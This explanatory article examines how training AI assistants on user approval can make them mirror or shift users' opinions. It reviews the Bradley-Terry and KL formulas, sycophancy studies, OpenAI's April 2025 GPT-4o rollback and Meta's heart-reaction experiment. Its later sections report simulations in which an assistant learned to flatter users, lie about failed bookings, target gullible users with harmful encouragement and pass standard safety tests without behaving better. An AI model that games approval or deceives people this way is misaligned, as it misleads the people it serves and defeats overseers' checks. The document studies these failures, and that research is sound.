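# Mutual drift between AI assistants trained on approval and the users who rate them

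## What would it mean for an assistant and its users to drift together?

Mutual drift occurs when an AI assistant and its users gradually change each other's views. Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use approval training, which adjusts the assistant toward answers that people, or a model imitating their judgments, rate more highly. Users take facts, arguments and advice from the assistant's answers. Opinions can therefore pass from users to the assistant through ratings and back to users through conversation.

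Suppose most of an assistant's users favour legal limits on rents. When asked whether such limits work, the assistant sometimes focuses on tenants who keep their homes and sometimes on landlords who stop building. Both answers are accurate. The users give more thumbs up to the answer about tenants, the developer trains the next version on those ratings, and the new version talks about tenants more often. People with no firm view then consult it, and some come to favour rent limits. They rate answers too, so the developer trains the following version on ratings from users who are even more likely to favour rent limits.

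Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop of this kind in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. Models learn human beliefs from data, reinforce them in conversation and learn the reinforced beliefs again in later training. The paper asks what equilibrium this process will reach. Another question is whether the models or the users will have changed more by then.

### Where ratings enter

An assistant is built on a language model, a very large set of adjustable numbers that produces text a fragment at a time. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model is trained to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), drawn from the public web, partners, people and other AI models. People with opinions wrote much of that material, so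 a model can have a slant before anyone rates its answers.

A freshly pretrained model makes a poor assistant. When asked about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Developers first train the model to imitate example answers written by people or other models, and then train it using ratings.

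In the standard procedure, a person sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. In the most common version, the gap between two scores determines the expected share of raters who prefer the higher-scoring answer, which is 50% with no gap and about 73% with a gap of one point. The assistant then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model limits how much the assistant changes.

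To win, an answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen. Lambert points out that both answers may be correct, or both wrong, and the comparison still counts as usable data. The two answers about rents are both accurate, so the rater chooses between them on some other basis, perhaps clarity, tone or the rater's politics. The reward model receives the choice but not the reason for it.

Ratings are one of several signals used in training. For mathematics and code, developers can use a program to compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. Companies also write down how the assistant should behave and train it to follow that text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 says this later training aims for behaviour in line with the values in a document called Claude's constitution. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025)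 says the company rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its own rulebook (the Model Spec) and liked by users, and that the relative weights of these rewards shape the result. The influence of ratings therefore depends on those weights, for which OpenAI gives no figures.

### Paid labellers and users who click

A rater is anyone whose judgment of answers enters training. Many raters are paid labellers, who compare answers under contract and follow long written instructions. Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models, and Anthropic engages crowd workers for what it calls preference selection. Labellers' own opinions can affect the reward model. Suppose they lean one way, the assistant moves toward them, and some members of the public change their minds after hearing its answers. Those new opinions would not feed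 directly back into training, because the public is not doing the rating.

Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down are rating an assistant they also use, so their ratings can influence the answers they later receive. The large companies reserve the right to train on these clicks. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a click lets the company train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may also train on thumbs feedback and the conversation around it, after separating the feedback from the user's account identity.

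However, permission to train on user data doesn't show that a developer does so. Lambert notes that some developers train directly on everyday users' choices, while others use them only to compare models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI discloses that interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex may go into training, but it doesn't specify whether users' ratings served as a reward. It did use ratings as a reward in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

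Labellers and users sometimes overlap, since a labeller may use the same assistant at home. Lambert lists as an open question whether rating answers all day changes a person's own preferences. Users can also influence a later model without rating anything, by writing web pages that end up in its pretraining text. This influence is slower and depends on what people write rather than what they approve of.

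Lambert, crediting the idea to the AI researcher John Schulman, asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the replies. Unlike a separate rater, someone who grades a response to a view they have just stated has a stake in being told they were right. In ordinary use, the person who rates a reply is nearly always the one who wrote the prompt.

### Following, leading and the anchor

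Slant is the political or ideological direction in which an assistant's wording and choice of facts lean. Following is a change in that slant caused by the audience's views, and leading is a change in the audience's views caused by the slant. If new housing research changes both what people believe and the text developers use to train the next model, the assistant and the public have moved together without following or leading, because neither caused the other's change.

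When an assistant and its users influence each other, it matters which side the joint outcome stays closer to. A party's independent position is where it would have stood without the other's influence. The anchor is the party, or outside standard, whose independent position is closest to the joint outcome.

Suppose opinion about rents is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and that without influencing each other the assistant would stand at 2 and its users at 8. With each new version, the assistant closes half of the gap between them, while the users close a tenth of it from their side. The two eventually settle at 7. The assistant has moved five points and the users only one, so the users are the anchor. If the two speeds were swapped, everyone would settle at 3, with the assistant as the anchor. In either case, a survey taken at the end would show the assistant and its users in complete agreement.

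An anchor can also lie outside both parties. Suppose the developer enforces a rule that answers on contested policies must give each side equal space, and this rule keeps pulling the assistant back to 5 regardless of how users rate its answers. If the pull is strong enough, the users may drift toward 5 as well. Facts can also act as an anchor on questions where someone can check the answer.

### One shared slant, or a mirror for each user

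So far we have assumed that the assistant has a single position. It may not, and the effect on users depends a good deal on whether it does.

Suppose 60% of raters favour rent limits, 40% oppose them, and each rater prefers the answer that leans their way. Suppose also that questions don't reveal the asker's view. The answer favouring limits then wins about 60% of comparisons, and training makes it more common for everybody. The model's average slant moves toward the majority, and users in the minority hear more of the majority's case than before.

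When users' questions hint at their views, the answer that earns approval depends on who is asking. One person may write as a struggling landlord, while another asks why greedy landlords get away with it. Both reward agreement, so the assistant scores highest by matching each user's views. The average slant across all conversations may hardly change, but few users hear a case against what they already think. The likely danger is polarisation, in which groups that started out on opposite sides move further apart.

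Mirroring of this sort overlaps with sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. An early study, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023), used the word for responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measure sycophancy by scoring how strongly an answer endorses the view a question implies, then averaging the scores only over questions whose implied view is false. They also note that other researchers extend the term to emotional validation and excessive praise.

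Slant and sycophancy can occur separately. An assistant that makes the same case for rent limits to tenants and landlords has a slant, but it isn't being sycophantic toward the landlords. If it instead praises rent limits to tenants and condemns them when talking to landlords, it is sycophantic but may have no slant on average.

A model can mirror a user without being retrained, by responding to what the person has just typed or to stored notes about them. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes AI companies building tools that retain details from chats, search histories and social media feeds. A year earlier, Qiu and colleagues thought developers mostly trained models on all users collectively. They believed that tailoring a model to each person would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

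*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that an assistant can influence users' beliefs even when it only reflects what they already think. A sycophantic assistant supplies examples that fit the user's hypothesis, whereas an impartial source would draw them from the world at large. The user does not know this and treats each example as independent evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that a user is 60% sure of a claim and believes the assistant's verdicts are right three times out of four. One agreeing reply should raise the user's confidence to about 82%, and a second, taken as fresh evidence, to about 93%. But if the assistant would have agreed whatever the truth was, the replies carried no information and the user should still be at 60%. A mistake about where the evidence came from is enough to produce this overconfidence, without any vanity or wishful thinking.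 A poll that counted only who is for and who is against would miss the change, because the user is on the same side as before but much surer of it.

### Why a match does not show who moved whom

An assistant's answers might closely match its users' opinions because the assistant has adapted to its users or because they have adopted its views. People might also have chosen an assistant that already suited them, or the assistant and its users might draw on the same websites.

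A correlation between A and B may arise because B causes A, a problem called reverse causality. For example, a town with a lot of crime may hire many police officers, and someone who saw both could wrongly conclude that police cause crime. The problem is worse for assistants and users because, in mutual drift, each may be changing the other. Researchers therefore need to measure each effect while holding the other constant.

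Knowing whether the users or the assistant changed first is only limited evidence of whether one influenced the other. A news event can change users' minds within a week but reach the assistant only when the developer releases a new version months later. The assistant would then appear to follow its users even if their ratings had no effect on it.

Researchers can learn more from a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes the suspected cause for some people but not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If a power cut darkens the east side of a town for an evening but not the west side, comparing bedtimes on the two sides gives a fair idea of whether electric light keeps people up, because nobody chose a side of town that day based on how sleepy they were.

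An instrument is a factor that shifts the supposed cause but can affect the outcome only through it. Suppose someone wants to know whether going to the gym improves sleep. Comparing members with non-members can't settle this, because good sleepers may have more energy for the gym. But if the gym gives out free passes by lottery, the pass can serve as an instrument. Say winners go twice a week more than losers and sleep 20 minutes longer a night. If the effect is proportional, each weekly visit adds about 10 minutes of sleep a night. This calculation fails if the pass also affects sleep in another way, for example because winners use it mainly for the sauna.

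An employer's choice of assistant on price alone might be a usable instrument for leading, the assistant's effect on its users, because it gives staff one slant or another regardless of their politics. An instrument for following, the users' effect on the assistant, needs to be a change in who does the rating, or in what raters think, that the assistant did not cause. A launch in a new country would bring in different raters, but it would be a poor instrument because it may also bring different laws and a different language. Researchers can also run experiments in which they assign people at random to differently slanted assistants, or train copies of one model on the ratings of different groups. Each design isolates one direction of influence, and combining the two takes further assumptions about how they interact over months or years.

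### News media as the closest well-studied case

Economists have faced the same puzzle with newspapers and television. A news outlet earns its revenue from an audience that already has opinions, and its reporting may change those opinions. When the outlet and its audience agree, the slant may come from demand (what the audience wants to hear) or from supply (the views of owners and journalists). *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) reviews the theory of how markets produce such bias. For assistants, users' ratings are part of demand, while a developer's written rules and choice of paid labellers are part of supply.

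Qiu and colleagues draw their closest analogy from the recommender systems that pick videos and posts on social media, rather than from newspapers. Like a personalised assistant, those systems fit what they show to each user. However, they mostly select things that other people made, whereas a newspaper, like an assistant, writes its own text. News is also a useful comparison because economists have studied following and leading separately, for instance by comparing newspapers' language with the politics of the places where they sell.

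The newspaper comparison fits a shared slant better than it fits mirroring. A printed newspaper gives every reader the same edition, so a reader who dislikes its politics has to buy another paper, whereas an assistant can give two people opposite answers. A newspaper subscription also reflects a reader's opinion of the whole paper, including the sport and the crossword, while a thumbs up applies to one answer. Ratings could therefore in principle convey users' opinions to an assistant much more precisely than sales convey readers' opinions to a newsroom.

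## How does training on approval pull an assistant toward its raters' opinions?

Approval training can amplify a small preference among raters into a large change in what the assistant tells people.

### From choices to scores

The usual reward model converts score gaps into expected shares of raters with the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

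P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The gap between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses answer A. If 60% of raters choose A, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is about 0.41. If 90% choose A, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is about 2.2. Only gaps matter, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a question would not change the odds.

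Developers don't know these percentages in advance, so they adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, so its scores depend on features that winning answers tended to share, such as a clear explanation or a friendly tone. If agreement with the asker was one of those features, new answers that agree will score somewhat higher for it.

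### From scores to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the next step, in which training finds the best possible balance between high scores and closeness to the starting model. It maximises

average score − (distance from the starting model) / β

where the distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number β is the optimisation strength. A higher β gives more weight to scores and less to staying close. The best balance has a simple form:

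new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × score) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × score) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. In this idealised version, training only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. If the starting model would never argue for rent limits, the trained model won't either, however high the score for doing so.

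From this form, Shapira and colleagues derive an exact expression for the change in any behaviour that someone can put a number on, whether that is agreeing with the user or mentioning landlords:

change in the behaviour = Cov(behaviour, e^(β × score)) / Z

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together, and here it is calculated across the starting model's answers to one prompt. Agreement becomes more common if the answers that agree also tend to have high values of e^(β × score), and less common if they tend to have low values. Even if raters reward confidence rather than agreement, agreement will increase if confident answers agree with the user more often.

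In a hypothetical example, a user wrongly believes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and the starting model agrees 40% of the time. Answers that agree score 1.0, and answers that correct the user score 0.5. At an optimisation strength of 2, an agreeing answer has a weight of e², about 7.39, and a correction has a weight of e¹, about 2.72. The average weight, Z, is 0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 × 2.72, or about 4.59. After training, the model agrees about 64% of the time (0.4 × 7.39 / 4.59). The covariance formula gives the same result. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × (7.39 − 2.72), or about 1.12, and dividing by 4.59 gives a rise of 24 percentage points.

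If the starting model agrees only 2% of the time, the same scores and optimisation strength raise agreement to only about 5%. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7 in both cases, but this adds little when the odds are tiny, so a model that is confident in its own answer changes little. This protection could weaken if a developer used each trained model as the starting point for the next. With the same scores every time, agreement would rise from 5% to 13%, then 29%, then 53%.

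Weak training shifts the assistant toward whichever kind of answer has the higher average score. Strong training gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, which can reverse the direction. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, a brilliant one, scores 3, so agreement has the higher average. If 40% of answers agree before training, an optimisation strength of 0.5 raises that share to about 45%, but a strength of 2 cuts it to about 11% because it favours the brilliant corrections much more heavily.

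A developer can also use a reward model without retraining the assistant. In best-of-N selection, the starting model writes N answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a behaviour is then

N × Cov(behaviour, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. As N grows, only answers near the top of the range count for much. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, a model that agrees 40% of the time would end up agreeing 87% of the time with four draws, since a correction would win only if all four answers were corrections. A model that starts at 2% would reach about 8%.

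### Why scores might favour agreement

Any preference for agreement has to come from the scores, and so from the ratings, because neither formula creates one. Shapira and colleagues look at comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, and average the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins each one. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters accurately, this average equals the gap between the mean scores of agreeing answers and corrections. If the formula fits only roughly, the average guarantees a reward for agreement only when it is large enough to outweigh the error.

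Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins about 54% of comparisons overall. But in log-odds, the ordinary answers score about +0.41 and the bad one scores −4.6, so the average is slightly negative. Weak training on these scores would make the model agree a little less.

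Raters may prefer an agreeing answer to a correct one because they find it kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief and think the answer is right. If shared belief explains the bias, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. They don't test this. If they are right, thumbs up from everyday users, who nearly always rate replies to their own prompts, should push an assistant toward agreement more strongly than comparisons by separate labellers.

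### How often reward models prefer agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions from the public collections TriviaQA (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), along with some multiple-choice problems, and added pressure from a user, either as a tentative wrong guess or as a challenge to the assistant's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, telling the assistant to support the user in half of them and to stick to the facts in the other half. They then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

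Average scores favoured correcting a mistake on most prompts, but they rewarded the model for confirming it on roughly 30% to 40%. The rates were similar for all three reward models.

The researchers then tested whether these scores predicted drift. They used best-of-N selection on answers from a different model, which received no instruction to agree or correct. Drawing more answers made sycophancy more common among the selected answers on prompts where agreement had earned the higher score, and rarer on the other prompts. The theory nearly guarantees some of this, because the same reward model measured the preference and picked the winners. The useful finding is that a preference measured on staged answers carried over to another model's uninstructed answers. That other model was also more sycophantic after developers trained it further with reinforcement learning.

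The 30% to 40% figure may be somewhat inaccurate because Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Telling a model to support the user can also make its answers warmer or less hedged, so some of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for that style. Companies often use much larger private reward models, which may behave differently.

### From false beliefs to contested opinions

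These experiments concern questions with right answers. Extending them to politics is an inference, not a finding of Shapira and colleagues, although their covariance formula applies equally well to a behaviour such as arguing for rent limits.

In the earlier example, 60% of raters favour rent limits and 40% oppose them. If a question gives no hint of the asker's view, the Bradley-Terry gap is 0.41. A model that starts by taking each side half the time would argue for rent limits 60% of the time after training at an optimisation strength of 1, which matches the share of raters who favour them. That figure would rise to 69% at a strength of 2 and about 88% at 5. Training therefore pulls the model toward its raters' average opinion, and strong training can push it well past that average.

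If the prompts reveal the asker's view, and 90% of raters choose whichever answer agrees with it, training at a strength of 1 would teach the same starting model to agree with the asker 90% of the time. It would argue for rent limits at that rate with tenants who favour them, and against rent limits at the same rate with landlords who oppose them.

Even when a prompt reveals the user's view, the assistant learns to mirror it only if people rate the replies to their own prompts or other raters reward agreement with the asker. A paid labeller might see that the asker is a landlord and still choose the answer that suits the labeller's own politics. If most labellers did this, the assistant would move toward the labellers' opinions even when talking to landlords.

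Contested opinions may also be easier to shift than facts. The formula gives the largest changes when the starting model is split between two answers, and a model is more likely to be split on rent limits than on the capital of France. Raters who know the answer to a factual question can also score the correction higher, but on rent limits they may have only their own politics to judge by.

### What raters rewarded in an early dataset

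The best-known evidence that people reward agreement comes from *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, a 2023 study by researchers mostly at Anthropic. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from one of the company's public collections of human comparisons and had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used these features to predict which answer people had preferred, with a formula much like Bradley-Terry in which each feature adds to or subtracts from an answer's score. The predictions were right for 71.3% of pairs held back for testing, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data.

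Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of approval, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, other things being equal. A six-point advantage, or a 56% chance of winning, corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, about half the gap in the muscle example. At an optimisation strength of 2, that gap would still raise agreement from 40% to about 52%.

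Such a prediction can't prove that raters chose an answer because it matched the user's views, since matching answers may also differ in ways that the 23 features miss. The researchers therefore also compared answers directly, using 266 common misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it favored the sycophantic answer almost half the time. Crowd workers also tended to choose explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's supposed false belief, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up. Their mistakes therefore seem to come more from difficulty spotting a good false argument than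 from a wish to hear that they were right.

Optimising against Claude 2's preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback on a piece of writing to whether the user liked it. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so some of the behaviour must have come from earlier training.

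### Sycophancy before approval training

Pretraining can evidently produce sycophancy, though it doesn't always. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed the tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same behaviour in the larger pretrained versions of Google's PaLM. Also in 2023, however, a blogger known as nostalgebraist repeated one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

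Yao and colleagues explain some of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 model versions from five families, at different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the pretrained models shifted toward B. They shifted more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger with a poor record, and later training almost always preserved this kind of ordering.

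The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. The pretrained models that the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained counterpart, but approval training isn't necessarily the cause. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave up correct answers most often after it had learned to imitate example answers, and training on preferences then made this less frequent. In OLMo 2, it became more frequent at each stage.

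*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tracked three small open models through their training, using three tests of sycophancy. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The test closest to measuring political slant describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks the model to take a side on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. A model unaffected by the user's view would agree with it about 50% of the time.

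| Model | After pretraining | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Tülu 3, SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 all agreed with users well over half the time before preference training. That training raised Tülu 3's rate of agreement by seven points but didn't raise SmolLM3's. OLMo 3's biggest increase came later, when its developers rewarded it for answers that a program could check. Training on approval is therefore one of several causes of mirroring, and usually not the largest in these models.

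A different test of OLMo 3 suggests the opposite. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of answers without building a separate reward model. On a test with more elaborate rebuttals, Yang and colleagues found that the rate rose only 3.3 points at the same stage, from 60.5% to 63.8%. The starting rates differ so much that the two tests clearly measure rather different things. For Tülu 3, both teams found that preference training made the model slightly less likely to give in.

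The rise in OLMo 3 is odd because its training pairs didn't reward agreement. Blank and colleagues checked for the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe and found agreement in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports very little sign of sycophancy in the data, and removing 30,000 suspect pairs only slightly reduced the behaviour.

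Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer. The large model caved to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it caved 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Training had apparently moved OLMo 3 toward the large model's general way of answering, including its habit of caving, which hardly appeared in the pairs. The labels on these pairs didn't come from human approval, so the result is little evidence about raters' opinions. But it does mean that a developer can't rule out a drift toward agreement just by checking that the preferred answers don't agree too much.

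The effects of training on approval are hard to separate from those of earlier training, because the earlier training can also pass on raters' preferences. Yang and colleagues note that their three models imitated example answers, many of them written by larger AI models that developers had already trained on preferences. Some of the agreement that appears at the imitation stage may therefore have begun with people rating a different assistant. Yang and colleagues could not measure how much, because the companies behind the larger models don't publish full details of how they trained them.

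## What happened when assistants were trained on users' own ratings?

When developers train an assistant on its own users' ratings, its behaviour moves toward whatever earns approval. A live experiment at Meta and a set of simulations showed this directly, and OpenAI thinks it helps explain why a ChatGPT update began flattering people in April 2025. Only the simulations touched on whether the assistant's political or moral opinions also move toward those of its users. None of this work tracked the opinions of real users.

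### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

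A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward takes half a point off a flattering answer, and the thumbs reward adds one point. If the primary reward has a weight of 90% and the thumbs reward 10%, flattery loses 0.35 points overall. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, it gains 0.1 points. Training would then make flattery more common, even though each reward still scores every answer as before.

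*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, had given a simpler explanation. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also described thumbs data as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but its later explanation called the thumbs reward an addition. Ratings may therefore have influenced earlier versions in some other way.

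Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. But this trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because it measured the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just trained the model to get.

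Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update because users had responded well. This case supports Yang and colleagues, who object to explaining sycophancy by users' preferences rather than developers' decisions. OpenAI decided how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should count, and it overrode its testers' doubts.

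OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company knew that the model was behaving badly. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

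Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour or personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early and change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

This episode is only weak evidence of following. OpenAI changed several things at once, and in neither of its explanations did it compare the update with a version that lacked the thumbs reward. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later tested 14 models and found that putting a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate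 agreement by about seven percentage points. They count agreement as inappropriate when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification.

The behaviour OpenAI describes is also closer to mirroring than to a shared slant. Its explanations include no measurements of the model's political or moral positions, or of any change in users' views.

### Heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of user approval much better. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers also considered thumbs, but hearts had the strongest positive correlation with whether a new user was still active in the second week.

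Researchers at Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart reaction from the user. They used it to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Every version had the same weights on the rewards for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

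| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain was an increase from about 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to 12.8. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

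Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores are meaningful in a Bradley-Terry reward model. If the published figures are on the reward model's original scale, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means a rater would prefer a typical baseline answer to a typical answer from the aggressive version about 56% of the time.

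The clearest side effect of training on hearts was that the model said goodbye more often, sometimes in reply to a greeting. People often add a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version could repeat its goodbyes turn after turn when a user typed something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The covariance formula predicts side effects like these.

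Replies also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

Because users were assigned at random and the versions were otherwise identical, the experiment shows that putting weight on users' approval changed the assistant's behaviour. It doesn't show that users' opinions changed the assistant's, because Han and colleagues studied tone, farewells and questions, but not agreement, political slant or moral judgments. They also had no reason to survey the users. To test whether the assistant came to follow users' opinions, they would have needed to train versions on hearts from groups with different views and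 see whether the answers diverged.

### Simulated users with different weaknesses

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied more harmful ways of winning approval before either of these cases became public. They used simulated users, partly because repeatedly releasing harmful models to real people would have been costly and ethically questionable.

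The researchers' main assistant was Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developers had already trained for safety. Another language model played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they trained the assistant to write more like it had in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and less like it had in the worst-rated sixteenth. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

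The conversations covered personal problems, bookings that failed because of a technical error, advice on risky choices and political questions. In each setting the assistant learned to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice, usually within a few rounds. It encouraged bad habits, lied about failed bookings, played down risks and agreed with users' political views, however extreme. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family showed similar problems.

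At first, all the simulated users rewarded these replies. The researchers then changed the conversations about personal problems so that only some users would approve of harmful encouragement. Notes supplied to the assistant described these users as gullible or overly dependent on it. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice.

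The assistant didn't need to be told which users were susceptible. In another version, the susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned to use that difference. When the opening messages were identical, the assistant could distinguish the two groups only by the rest of the conversation. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with other users.

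This is a more extreme form of mirroring than giving tenants and landlords opposite answers about rent limits. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid labeller who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that labellers share.

Safeguards helped in some settings and failed in others. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data in some runs, but this did little to reduce the harm. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. With this filter, the assistant in the booking setting stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase after the harmful training. Extra safety training sometimes improved a model's scores without improving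 its behaviour toward susceptible users.

The political setting comes closest to testing whether the assistant follows its users' views. The simulated users were liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right, and their questions hinted at their views. The assistant often agreed with them before training and learned to agree more strongly. It did so with every group, so it was mirroring users rather than shifting toward one political position. The researchers fixed the users' politics in advance, so the simulation could not show whether the assistant would change them.

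The setting about risky choices did allow for an effect on users, and as training went on, simulated users became more likely to do the risky thing they had asked about. But a language model estimated that likelihood, and the researchers had arranged for users who took the risk to enjoy it and rate the assistant more highly. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The result shows that training on ratings can reward an assistant for influencing its users, but not how easily real people are influenced.

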